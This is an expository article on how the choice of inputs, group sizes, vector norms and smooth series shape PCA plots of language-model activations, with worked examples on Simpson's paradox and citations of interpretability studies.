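# How the choice of inputs changes PCA plots of neural network activations, and what can be concluded from them

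## What does a PCA plot of activations show?

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many variables with a few new ones while keeping as much of the data's spread as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace it to early papers by Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling and note that it became practical for large datasets only with electronic computers. Researchers who study neural networks now record the numbers that a language model computes while it processes hundreds or thousands of texts, use PCA to plot each text as a point in two dimensions, and look for clusters, lines and axes. They have used such plots to support claims about how models represent truth, emotions and personas. But the plot depends on both the model and the choice of texts, and it is hard to tell by eye which of them produced a pattern.

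### From prompts to a table of numbers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation, or a "hidden state" in many papers. The model's design sets the length of this vector, which is 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 2,048 in Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model from 2026. Qwen 3.5-2B has 24 layers, so a sentence of 20 tokens produces 480 activations.

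PCA needs a table with one row per input, so the researcher picks a layer and reduces its activations at many token positions to one vector. One option is to keep only the activation at the last token. In these models each position draws on the tokens before it, so only the last position's activation depends on the whole text. The other option is token averaging, which takes the mean of the activations over an input's tokens, often only those in the model's reply. Neither option is always better. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried both while looking for a direction that separates correct programs from faulty ones, and the better choice differed between the two benchmarks.

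Two recent studies show how different the resulting tables can be. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used the last-token activations of 20,000 sentences and their 20,000 translations. The table for each layer had 40,000 rows and, for Qwen 3.5-2B, 2,048 columns. To map the characters a model can play, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had models answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each of 275 roles, such as bard or consultant. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, then averaged again over all the replies that played a role well enough. Their tables had only 377 to 463 rows, each representing a role rather than a text.

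### The procedure

PCA turns such a table into a plot in four steps.

1. Subtract the mean. The researcher computes the average row x̄ and subtracts it from every row, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
2. Form the covariance matrix, C = XᵀX / (n − 1), where X is the centred table and n the number of rows. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each coordinate. The other entries measure how far two coordinates rise and fall together.
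3. Find the eigenvectors of C: the vectors v of length one for which Cv = λv, with λ a plain number. These are the principal components, and λ is the variance of the data along v. Sorted by λ, the first is PC1 and the next PC2.
4. Project. An input with activation x gets the coordinate (x − x̄) · v₁ on the first axis and (x − x̄) · v₂ on the second.

The components are eigenvectors because the variance along a direction v is vᵀCv, and maximising this over vectors of length one gives the equation in step 3. Each further component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. PCA imposes these right angles even if the network's own directions don't have them. If a model represented two properties along directions 60 degrees apart, at most one of them could coincide with a component.

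The equation holds for both v and −v, so the sign of a component is arbitrary, and a plot may come out mirrored in different software. Scaling matters more, because some programs divide each column by its standard deviation before running PCA and, as Jolliffe and Cadima point out, the components of the rescaled table are not the same as those of the original.

None of the four steps uses a label. If a published plot shows true statements as red dots and false ones as blue, the researcher added the colours after PCA had placed the dots, so a clean separation by colour looks like a discovery. Without labels, the axes also follow whatever varies most in the table, whether or not it interests the researcher. Jolliffe and Cadima stress that the dataset at hand defines the components, and describe the main uses of PCA as descriptive rather than inferential.

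Their example is a set of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each. PC1 gives all nine measurements weights of the same sign, so it represents overall size. PC2 contrasts length with height and width, so it represents an aspect of shape. The two clusters in the plot probably come from two kinds of early mammal. Anyone can check these interpretations of PC1 and PC2 against the weights, because the measurements have names. The 2,048 coordinates of an activation are unnamed, so a researcher has to interpret a component by looking at which inputs lie at its two ends. Lu and colleagues did this when they found bards and ghosts at one end of PC1 and reviewers and consultants at the other. The choice of inputs therefore affects both how the axis is fitted and how it is named.

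### What explained variance measures

The explained variance of a component is its λ divided by the sum of all the λs. In the fossil data, PC1 accounts for 78.8% of the variance and PC2 for 16.7%, so the two-dimensional plot preserves over 95% of the variance in the original nine dimensions. Plots of activations often preserve far less, and distances in the plot are then a poor guide to distances in the full space.

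The percentage of variance explained always refers to a particular set of inputs. Lu and colleagues found that 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, were enough to explain 70% of the variance among the role vectors. The same components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in 18,777 ordinary chat replies, and Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest has to do with the replies' content and syntax. The claim that persona space is low-dimensional therefore applies to the role vectors. The share of variance explained by a single direction also depends on the inputs. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fitted a truth direction on each of nine tasks and found that these directions accounted for 0.5% to 29% of the variance at the same layer, so a plot of the top components can miss a concept altogether.

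Explained variance also doesn't measure importance to the model's computation. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, lists among PCA's assumptions that large variance marks important structure, and calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. It fails in GPT-2. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions account for 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small. Keeping only the top 32 components, which account for 99%, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 29 to 269. Quemy also shifted the activations a small, fixed distance along various directions and measured the change in the model's predictions in nats, a unit of difference between probability distributions. The change averaged 0.12 nats for the eight directions with the most variance and 0.56 for random directions. Salfati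 (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only eight components in the middle blocks of GPT-2, about 95% of the variance, and perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. Salfati describes the importance of a direction as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes along it, and PCA measures only the variance.

GPT-2 is an extreme case, though. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, the variance was spread over many more directions, and keeping the top components preserved predictions about as well as keeping the directions with the most effect on the output. Both studies measured next-word prediction in general, so they don't show whether a given component matters for a particular behaviour. A component with a large share of the variance may or may not be important.

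### Pooled and stratified PCA

A group is a subset of inputs that share a known property, such as language, topic or dataset. Suppose a researcher collects 200 English prompts and 200 Japanese prompts, and half of the prompts in each language are polite and half are rude. Pooled PCA fits one set of axes to the activations from all 400 prompts, while stratified PCA fits a separate set for each language.

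In an invented example, the activations have 20 dimensions. The means of the two languages are 10 units apart in one direction, and the means of the polite and rude prompts are 4 units apart in a perpendicular direction. Random scatter adds a variance of 1 in every direction, or 20 in total. Two equally large groups whose means are a distance D apart add D²/4 to the variance, so language adds 25 and politeness adds 4. The total variance over all 400 prompts is 20 + 25 + 4 = 49. Within one language, the total is 20 + 4 = 24, because subtracting that language's own mean removes the variance due to language.

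| Analysis | What PC1 separates | Variance explained by PC1 | Variance along the politeness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 400 prompts | English from Japanese | 26/49 = 53% | 5/49 = 10% |
| English only, 200 prompts | polite from rude | 5/24 = 21% | 5/24 = 21% |
| Japanese only, 200 prompts | polite from rude | 5/24 = 21% | 5/24 = 21% |

The model and its activations are the same in all three rows. Politeness moves from the second axis to the first, and its share of the variance doubles, only because the researcher changed the data given to PCA. Real prompts also differ in subject and length. If subject matter added a variance of 8 along another direction, it would be PC1 in the English-only plot and politeness would be PC2, so plotting each language separately does not guarantee that the property of interest comes first.

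*No Universal Courtesy* (Kumar, 2026) released data of this shape, with 1,500 prompts in three languages and five categories of politeness. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to the example. It built word vectors from the activations of text encoders and applied PCA to sentences represented by those vectors. With English and Japanese merged, a plot of PC1 and PC2 separated the words by language. With English alone, PC1 had a correlation of −0.63 with human ratings of how formal 960 emails were (the sign of a component is arbitrary). The comparison is not exact because the encoder changed along with the inputs. The merged vectors came from a multilingual encoder and the English ones from its English counterpart.

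The first axis also need not separate inputs by language at every layer. The plots in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) show languages separating more easily in the early and late layers and overlapping more in the middle ones.

### Difference of means, probes and steering

PCA ignores labels, but much of the later evidence comes from methods that use them. The simplest starts from a contrast set, two collections of inputs meant to differ in one concept. The difference of means is one collection's average activation minus the other's, and researchers score a new input by projecting its activation onto this direction. Ribeiro and colleagues compare the difference of means with a variant of PCA that takes the first component of the differences between matched pairs. That variant loses the concept whenever something else, such as length or formatting, varies more from pair to pair.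 The difference of means always retains the concept, but mixes it with everything else that systematically distinguishes the two collections.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled activations to predict a property of the input. Training can find a useful direction even when the activations vary little along it. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained probes to tell which of five languages a text was in and got over 90% accuracy in six models, at every layer after the initial embedding. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

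Researchers often grade a probe, or any direction that assigns scores, by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the direction separates the cases well but ranks them in reverse. For example, if a direction ranks polite prompts above rude ones with an AUROC of 0.95 in English and 0.05 in Japanese, it separates them equally well in both languages, but in Japanese the rude prompts usually score higher.

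Steering tests whether a direction in the activations affects behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running and checks whether the output changes. Srivastav fitted pooled PCA to English and Chinese sentences, searched the top 150 components for the one that best separated the languages, and steered Qwen 3.5-2B along it. At layer 18, the share of Chinese characters in replies to English prompts reached 99%, compared with 3% when steering by the same amount in a random direction. Pooling was the right choice there because the difference between the groups was the subject of the study. Steering still has limits as evidence. When Srivastav removed the component during replies to Chinese prompts, the output stayed almost entirely Chinese after removal at an early or middle layer, and turned largely to English only after removal at the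 last layer. Strong enough steering also stops the model from doing its task. On 200 school science questions, it produced Chinese every time but no valid answers.

### Two opposite errors

One error is to mistake a difference between groups of prompts for a concept. Suppose that most of the polite prompts in a collection happen to be Japanese and most of the rude ones English. PC1 of the merged data will be the language axis from the example above, but it will also separate polite from rude prompts fairly well, so a researcher who colours the dots by politeness may call it a politeness axis. A difference of means or a probe computed from the same prompts can also pick up language instead of politeness. Testing the axis within a single language would reveal the mistake, because its AUROC for politeness would fall to about 0.5.

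The opposite error is to assume that a pattern found in one group of inputs holds for others. Suppose a researcher uses only English prompts, finds a clear axis from polite to rude, and concludes that this is how the model represents politeness in general. For Japanese prompts, the model might use the same direction, its reverse, or an unrelated one. The English plot would look the same in all three cases because it includes no Japanese prompts.

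Splitting the inputs by language guards against the first mistake and invites the second, and merging them does the reverse.

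## Why do the components change, and when does a relationship reverse?

Merging groups produces a covariance matrix that is the sum of the average variation within the groups and the variation between their means. PCA uses only this sum, so it cannot separate the two parts. But the sum is simple enough that a researcher can calculate by hand how large or how distant a group must be to determine the direction of PC1.

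### Within-group and between-group covariance

Take an input with activation x that belongs to group g. Let x̄ be the mean of all inputs and x̄_g the mean of the group. Then

x − x̄ = (x − x̄_g) + (x̄_g − x̄)

The pooled covariance matrix is the average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ over all inputs. (Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes almost no difference with hundreds of inputs.) Multiplying out the right-hand side gives four products. Two of them combine an input's deviation from its group mean with a quantity that is constant within the group, and they average to zero because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. The other two remain:

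C = Σ p_g C_g + Σ p_g (x̄_g − x̄)(x̄_g − x̄)ᵀ

Here p_g is the share of the inputs in group g, and C_g is that group's covariance matrix. The first sum is the within-group covariance, an average of the groups' matrices weighted by size. The second is the between-group covariance, which depends only on the groups' means and sizes. Statisticians call this decomposition the law of total covariance. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves it for geographic data, where the groups are zones on a map, but the proof holds for any way of dividing the inputs.

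With two groups, the second sum simplifies. Let the groups' shares be p and 1 − p, and let d be the first group's mean minus the second's. The overall mean is the average of the group means weighted by their shares, so the first group's mean differs from it by (1 − p)d and the second's by −pd. The between-group covariance is then p(1 − p)²ddᵀ + (1 − p)p²ddᵀ, which simplifies to p(1 − p)ddᵀ. It adds a variance of p(1 − p)|d|² along the line between the means and none at right angles to it. For equal shares, p(1 − p) is 1/4, which gives the D²/4 in the earlier example of English and Japanese prompts.

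The same algebra explains two patterns in PCA plots that are easy to misread. The larger of two groups always lies nearer the origin. If 90% of the prompts are neutral and 10% are emotional, the neutral ones will cluster near the centre because there are more of them, so their position isn't evidence that the model represents neutrality as a midpoint. The means of k groups also span at most k − 1 dimensions, so three groups whose means are far apart in different directions will form a triangle in a plot of PC1 and PC2, whatever the inputs are about.

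### How group sizes move PC1

This example uses the English and Japanese prompts again, with new invented numbers and only two coordinates. The first coordinate, x, rises with politeness, and the second, y, rises with formality. Within each language, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is +0.8, so more polite prompts tend to be more formal. The English prompts have mean (2, −2) and the Japanese prompts have mean (−2, 2).

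Within either language, PC1 is the direction (1, 1), along which politeness and formality rise together. It has a variance of 1.8 out of a total of 2. The direction (1, −1), along which one rises as the other falls, has a variance of only 0.2. The means of the two languages differ by (4, −4), which lies along this second direction and has a squared length of 32. Merging the languages in equal shares therefore adds 32/4 = 8 to the variance in that direction, raising it to 8.2, or 82% of the new total of 10. PC1 turns by 90 degrees to (1, −1), and a researcher who saw only the merged plot might conclude that the model represents politeness and formality as opposites.

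The size of this effect depends on the proportion of prompts in each language. In the table, only the proportion of Japanese prompts changes, while the means and the within-language covariance stay fixed.

| Share of Japanese prompts | Variance along (1, 1) | Variance along (1, −1) | PC1 | Variance explained by PC1 | Correlation of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.80 | 8.20 | (1, −1) | 82% | −0.64 |
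| 20% | 1.80 | 5.32 | (1, −1) | 75% | −0.49 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 3.08 | (1, −1) | 63% | −0.26 |
| 5.3% | 1.80 | 1.80 | undefined (tie) | 50% | 0.00 |
| 3% | 1.80 | 1.13 | (1, 1) | 61% | +0.23 |
| 0% | 1.80 | 0.20 | (1, 1) | 90% | +0.80 |

PC1 switches direction when 0.2 + 32p(1 − p) = 1.8, which gives p ≈ 5.3%. In a set of 1,000 prompts, PC1 would be (1, 1) with 52 Japanese prompts and (1, −1) with 53. The model computes the same activation for each prompt in both cases. Near the switch, the two variances are almost equal, so a small gap between the variances of the first two components suggests that PC1 could easily have come out differently with a slightly different set of prompts.

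More generally, suppose the groups have the same covariance and their means differ by a vector d along one of its components. If p is one group's share of the inputs, PC1 switches to the group difference once p(1 − p)|d|² exceeds the largest within-group variance minus the within-group variance along d. Because the distance is squared, doubling the distance between the two languages would lower the required share to about 1.3%. A single prompt out of 1,000 can also redirect PC1 if it lies more than about 40 units from the rest.

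This condition doesn't depend on the total variance. Suppose an activation has 2,000 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 within each group, except for one direction with a variance of 10. Two equal groups whose means are 8 units apart in another direction add 16 to the variance there. With enough inputs to estimate the covariance accurately, the direction between the means becomes PC1, with a variance of 17 out of a total of 2,025. A difference between datasets can therefore account for under 1% of the total variance and still define the horizontal axis of the plot.

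Merging groups can also destroy an axis when the group means are identical. Suppose politeness and formality each had a variance of 1, with a correlation of +0.8 in English and −0.8 in Japanese, and the two languages had the same mean and equal shares of the data. PC1 would explain 90% of the variance within each language. In the merged data, the two covariance matrices would average to a variance of 1 in every direction, so no direction would explain more variance than any other. Subtracting each group's mean before PCA removes the between-group term but doesn't prevent this, which is why some of the methods for grouped data described later compare the groups' covariance matrices.

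Population geneticists have dealt with the effect of group sizes for much longer. They apply PCA to people's genetic variants and read ancestry and migration from the plot. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, showed that with two populations the variance explained by PC1 equals the share of variance that lies between them. In simulations of nine populations on a grid, where neighbours exchanged migrants, equal samples reproduced the grid and unequal samples distorted it. McVean considered sub-sampling to more equal sizes the only way to avoid this. Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, argued that geneticists should stop using PCA and re-evaluate 32,000 to 216,000 studies. With 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 Asians and 20 Oceanians, Elhaik found that the East Asians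 looked like a mixture of the other three groups. With 10 Europeans and 15 Asians instead, the Europeans fell between two other groups. However, the range of 32,000 to 216,000 is an estimate of how many papers interpret such plots, not of how many reached conclusions that depend on sample sizes. *A cautionary note on the use of unsupervised machine learning algorithms* (2020), a paper on malaria parasites, takes a milder view. It says PCA has a solid theoretical basis in genetics, but warns that uneven sampling can skew it severely. More recent studies keep the method and adjust for group size. *Tracing the introduction of the invasive common myna using population genomics* (2023) compared PCA on full and subsampled data and found a distortion in the full set, and *The peruvian genome project* (2025) weighted its samples inversely to the size of their group.

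### From covariance to correlation

Claims about activations are often claims about correlation, for example that politer prompts are also more formal. Dividing the decomposition by the standard deviations of x and y gives

r = η_x η_y r_B + √((1 − η_x²)(1 − η_y²)) r_W

Here r is the pooled correlation, r_B is the correlation between the group means (weighted by group size), and r_W is the correlation within groups. η_x² is the share of the variance of x that lies between groups, and η_y² is the same share for y.

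In the example with equal shares, x has a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from the difference between the languages, so η_x² is 0.8, and η_y² is also 0.8. The correlation between the two means is −1, because two points always lie on a line and this line slopes downwards. The pooled correlation is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.64, although the correlation is +0.8 in each language.

The identity goes back to 1950, when sociologists often had only percentages for whole areas and used correlations between areas in place of correlations between people. Robinson solved the equation for r_B in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* to show how much the two correlations can differ. In the 1930 US census, about 9.9% of the foreign-born population aged ten or over was illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born, which gives a correlation of +0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy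 across individuals. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents was −0.526. States with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, even though immigrants were more often illiterate. The correlation strengthened to −0.619 when Robinson used nine large regions instead of states, so the result also depended on how coarse the groups were.

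(Robinson describes r_W as a weighted average of the correlations in the separate groups. This is exact when all the groups have the same spread. Huang's version, which divides the average within-group covariance by the within-group standard deviations, is exact in every case.)

Robinson's problem arises in studies of activations whenever each row of the table is an average. In the persona maps of Lu and colleagues, each row averages one role's replies, so PCA uses the covariance between roles and almost none of the covariance within them. An axis that separates bards from reviewers doesn't necessarily describe how replies within the bard role differ from each other. This may partly explain why the role components explained so little of the variance in ordinary chat replies.

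The two weights in the identity add up to 1 only if x and y have the same between-group share. Otherwise they add up to less, and merging weakens the correlation. In Huang's example with three zones, 13% of the variance of one variable and 6% of the variance of the other lie between zones. The correlation is +0.99 between the zone means, +0.14 within zones, and +0.21 overall. An almost perfect relationship between groups can therefore coexist with a weak one in the full data when little of the variance is between groups.

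### Simpson's paradox and Yule's paradox

The pooled correlation has the opposite sign to the within-group correlation when r_B and r_W have opposite signs and the between-group term is the larger of the two:

η_x η_y |r_B| > √((1 − η_x²)(1 − η_y²)) |r_W|

Huang proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient. In the running example, it holds when the between-group share of the variance exceeds 0.8/1.8, or 44%. The share reaches 44% when 5.3% of the prompts are Japanese.

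Such a reversal is usually called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson. In Simpson's own example, the association disappears rather than changing sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) reproduces the figures. Overall, 50% of both treated and untreated patients recovered, but the treated recovered more often among men (about 61% to 57%) and among women (44% to 40%). The overall rates were equal because most of the treated patients were women, who recovered less often, and most of the untreated were men. The two terms of the identity cancelled exactly.

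Merging groups can also create an association that doesn't exist within any of them. George Udny Yule described this effect in 1903, and it is now called Yule's association paradox. In the running example, it occurs if we set the correlation within each language to zero. Each language then forms a round cloud with no direction of greatest variance. The merged data have a correlation of −0.8, and PC1 explains 90% of the variance, more than it did when there was a real relationship within the languages. Karl Pearson found a case in skull measurements. According to the wiki page *Simpson paradox*, length and breadth had a correlation of 0.087 among males and −0.042 among females, but 0.197 when Pearson merged the sexes.

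In work on activations, it is better to distinguish Yule's case from Simpson's paradox, because they call for different corrections. Philosophers and statisticians often treat the first as a special kind of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia does this, and places both under a wider "amalgamation paradox", in which the overall association is stronger or weaker than in every group. Suppose a researcher uses merged data to find a direction that predicts formality. If the sign has truly reversed, the direction will rank the prompts within each language in the wrong order, with an AUROC below 0.5. The activations do contain a relationship between the two properties, but the researcher has its sign wrong. In Yule's case, the AUROC within each language will be about 0.5, and there is no relationship within a language to recover. The language axis mistaken for a politeness axis in the previous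 section is an example of Yule's case.

*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example of Yule's paradox with only seven records in two groups. An outcome never occurs in the first group and always occurs in the second, so no other property can predict it within either group. A second property is slightly more common in the second group. When the groups are merged, the outcome rate is 67% for records with that property and 50% for the rest.

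They also searched real datasets for reversals and found that between 20% and 48% of the reversals were duplicates, for instance because two properties divided the records in the same way. Collections of prompts often have this problem. If all the Japanese prompts come from one dataset and all the English ones from another, a reversal between languages is also a reversal between datasets, and reanalyzing the same prompts cannot show which is responsible.

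Merging groups can reverse a relationship only if the groups' means differ on both measurements. With two groups, the between-group covariance of x and y is p(1 − p) times the difference in mean x times the difference in mean y, so it is zero if either difference is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the equivalent theorem for tables of counts. The measurement y can also be a label, such as 1 for polite and 0 for rude. If every language has the same proportion of polite prompts, merging the languages cannot reverse the sign of the average within-language association between politeness and any coordinate of the activations. PC1 can still reflect language, as the earlier 20-dimensional example showed.

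In simulations of random tables by Pavlides and Perlman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, the probability of a reversal was at most about 3%. The Encyclopedia expresses doubt that this figure carries over to real data, which researchers can divide in many ways. The figure is an especially poor guide to prompt collections, because their groups are often different datasets with large differences in length, format and subject, which makes the between-group shares high. Another of Huang's theorems shows that someone free to choose the groups can produce almost any correlation between the group means, which matters for the later question of when to split the inputs.

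### A rotated axis and a reversed correlation

In the table above, PC1 changes direction at the same point as the correlation changes sign. This happens because x and y have equal variances in that example, so PC1 is (1, 1) whenever the correlation is positive and (1, −1) whenever it is negative. In general, either change can happen without the other.

PC1 can turn without the relationship between x and y reversing. This happens if the covariance within each language stays the same but the means move to (0, 4) and (0, −4), so that the languages differ only in mean y. With equal shares of each language, the variance of y rises from 1 to 17, and PC1 turns about 42 degrees, from the diagonal to within three degrees of the y axis. The covariance of x and y is still 0.8 because the languages have the same mean x. The correlation therefore stays positive, though the larger variance of y lowers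 it to 0.19.

For the opposite case, suppose that within each language x has variance 100, y has variance 1, and their correlation is +0.5. PC1 then lies almost along the x axis. If the language means are at (5, −2) and (−5, 2), merging the languages changes the correlation to −0.2 but turns PC1 by only about five degrees. Anyone comparing the PC1 of one language with the PC1 of the merged data would call the axis stable and miss that the relationship between x and y had reversed.

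The angle between two versions of PC1 therefore shows whether the direction of greatest variance has changed, whereas a change of sign in a correlation concerns two particular measurements, which may have little to do with PC1. This can easily happen in activation studies, since a few coordinates may have far more variance than the rest, as Quemy found in the final layer of GPT-2 small.

PCA plots have a built-in version of Simpson's original example, because the PC1 and PC2 coordinates always have zero correlation over the inputs used for the fit. By the decomposition, the within-group and between-group covariances of these coordinates must cancel. If the group means slope upwards across the plot, the groups themselves must on average slope downwards. Flipping the sign of one axis reverses both slopes. In the example with means at (0, 4) and (0, −4), each language forms a tilted cloud with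 a correlation of about 0.80 between its PC1 and PC2 coordinates, and the offset between the two clouds brings the overall correlation to zero. PCA guarantees that clusters tilt on average against a sloping line between their centres, so this pattern is not by itself evidence of a reversal in the model's representation.

### Principal components across five collections of text

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured how much the components of two embedding models change with the choice of text. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector. The two models were Google's gemini-embedding-2, which produces vectors of 3,072 numbers, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which produces vectors of 4,096.

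The study used about 90 million embeddings per model, mostly of questions, answers and passages. They came from 13 datasets, which the study combined into five mixtures. One mixture contained all 13 datasets. Two others split 12 of them by whether they include Wikipedia data, and the last two split the same 12 at random. The remaining multilingual dataset appeared only in the full mixture.

Peng and colleagues fitted a PCA and a sparse autoencoder to each mixture. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns many directions (here 16,384) and approximates each vector as a sum of a few of them (here at most 64). Unlike principal components, these directions don't have to be at right angles. Many correspond to recognisable subjects, such as Cheddar cheese or trade tariffs.

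They then looked for matches between the directions from different mixtures. Two directions could match if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46 degrees), and each direction could have only one partner. They ignored the sign of the cosine for principal components. Between 26% and 59% of the sparse autoencoder's directions had a match in another mixture. For principal components, the median share with a match was 1% and the maximum was 15%. Excluding directions with more than one possible partner barely changed the results.

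No pair of mixtures had more than 15% of its PCA components in common, even though some mixtures share much of their text. One of the random mixtures, for example, shares 31 million embeddings with the Wikipedia mixture, about 84% of its total. Randomness in the fitting cannot explain the low PCA figures, because PCA gives the same answer every time on the same data. Sparse autoencoders, however, depend on their random starting point. Two runs on identical data from the Google model matched on 87% of directions when the autoencoders had 4,096 directions each, and on 54.5% when they had 32,768, so some of the autoencoder mismatches between mixtures would have occurred even if the text had not changed.

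Peng and colleagues explain the difference with a theory in which each vector is a sum of a few basic features out of a very large number. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sparse autoencoder recovers the features that are most common in its training data, so two mixtures should yield the same direction for any feature that is common in both. Their data fit this prediction, since directions that were active more often in both mixtures were more likely to have a match. Each principal component, by contrast, blends whatever varies together in the mixture, so it isn't tied to a single feature. The components must also be at right angles to each other, so a change in one forces changes in others.

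The result is much weaker evidence about PC1 and PC2, the only components in most plots. Peng and colleagues compared all 3,072 or 4,096 components and weighted them equally, regardless of how much variance each explained, so the score doesn't show what happened to the first two. If PC1 and PC2 were identical in two mixtures and no other component matched, the score for the Google model would be 2/3,072, or 0.07%. If PC1 and PC2 had changed completely but several hundred minor components matched, the score could reach 15%.

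Minor components can also fail the test when several of them have nearly equal variances, as at the 5.3% share in the table, because a slight change in the data can then rotate them freely among themselves. Two mixtures might produce the same 100-dimensional subspace but with every axis in it different. The first few components often have larger gaps between their variances and should be more stable, unless a change in the mixture brings in a group with a distant mean.

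The test was lenient in other respects. It ignored order, so PC2 in one mixture could match PC40 in another, even though a plot of the first two components would not show PC40. It also allowed large angles. The 42-degree turn in the example above, where PC1 moved from the diagonal almost to the y axis, has a cosine of 0.74 and would count as a match.

The study also used finished embeddings of whole texts rather than activations inside a chat model, which Peng and colleagues suggest testing next. For now, their figures are good evidence that a complete set of principal components depends on the mixture of text as well as the model. To measure how stable PC1 and PC2 are, researchers have to refit PCA on different mixtures for each model and layer, and compare both the angle and the rank of the components.

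## Can a plot show structure the model does not use, or hide structure it has?

Even when all the inputs come from one dataset, PC1 and PC2 may reflect the length of the activation vectors, the smoothness of an ordered series, or the averaging that produced the rows of the table, rather than the concept under study. A plot can also show no sign of a property that a probe can detect with 99% accuracy.

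### Vector length

An activation has a direction and a length, also called its norm. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 85 short prompts, some of them coherent statements and the others contradictions, paradoxes or open conceptual questions. At layer 12, PC1 explained 92.2% of the variance in the last-token activations, but it almost exactly tracked their length, with a correlation of 0.99995. When Lee rescaled every activation to length one and ran PCA again, PC1 explained only 26.1%.

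Subtracting the mean does not prevent PC1 from mainly reflecting the length of the activations. Suppose that every activation has the form s·u + e, where u is a direction shared by all inputs, s is the activation's size along u, and e is everything else. Centring removes the average of s but leaves its variation. If s averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 50, it adds a variance of 2,500 along u. If e has a total variance of 200 across all other dimensions, PC1 will be u, with 2,500/2,700 = 93% of the variance. Since s is much larger than e, the length of each activation is almost exactly s, and its correlation with PC1 is close to 1. A few coordinates that are very large in every activation and vary by 5% between inputs are enough to produce this effect.

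Mixing token positions can have a similar effect. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, prompts with identical layouts, so that each token position had the same role in all of them. At one layer, the average length of the activations was 24.1 at one position and 10.8 at the next. If PCA were run on activations from both positions together, they would form two groups with distant means, and the difference between the groups could define PC1 whatever the prompts were about. A single very large activation can also redirect PC1, as the one distant prompt did in the earlier example.

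Rescaling activations to length one is a useful check, but it discards differences in length, which sometimes carry information. In the same model, activations at the last token were 4.5% longer for material learned late in training than for material learned early.

Rescaling can also create a shape. In *Beyond Explained Variance*, Marchetti (2026) reanalysed the 88 fossil teeth described earlier and argued that the apparent clusters in the PCA plot belong to a ring. The ring was clear only with cosine distance, which ignores the length of the vectors. But about 94% of the variance in these data lies in a plane, and any cloud of points surrounding the origin in a plane becomes a circle when length is ignored. The distance measure could therefore have produced the ring.

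### Arcs and waves from smooth data

The rows of a table often have a natural order, such as by token position, year or count. If neighbouring rows have similar activations, PCA tends to arrange the rows in an arc, whatever changes along the series. Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect.

A random walk can produce a curved PCA plot. In a series of 100 vectors with many thousands of dimensions, where each vector is the previous one plus a new random step, nothing curves or repeats. Yet the PC1 coordinate of row t closely follows half a cosine wave, cos(πt/100), and the PC2 coordinate follows a full one, cos(2πt/100). Slow waves come first because random steps accumulate over many rows, so most of the variation is slow. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, PC2 is approximately a quadratic function of PC1, and the rows lie in order along a parabola.

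In a random walk, the variance of the k-th component is roughly proportional to 1/k², which gives 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3. A plot of the first two components would show a tidy, ordered curve that preserves 76% of the variance, even though every step was random.

Neuroscientists have met the same problem in recordings of brain activity over time. Shinn (2023, PNAS) describes "phantom oscillations", waves that appear in the components when the data contain no oscillation. According to a summary in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), they can result from noise, smoothness across time or space, or small shifts between observations. Each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) make the broader point that PCA optimises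 a statistical property of the data, which need not agree with the most intuitive explanation of the plot.

The effect of shifts follows from a short calculation in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014). Suppose that a group of neurons all follow the same brief rise and fall, z(t), and that neuron i does so with strength aᵢ. The data then have exactly one component. If researchers record the neurons in separate sessions, the response of neuron i may be off by a small time τᵢ, and

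aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

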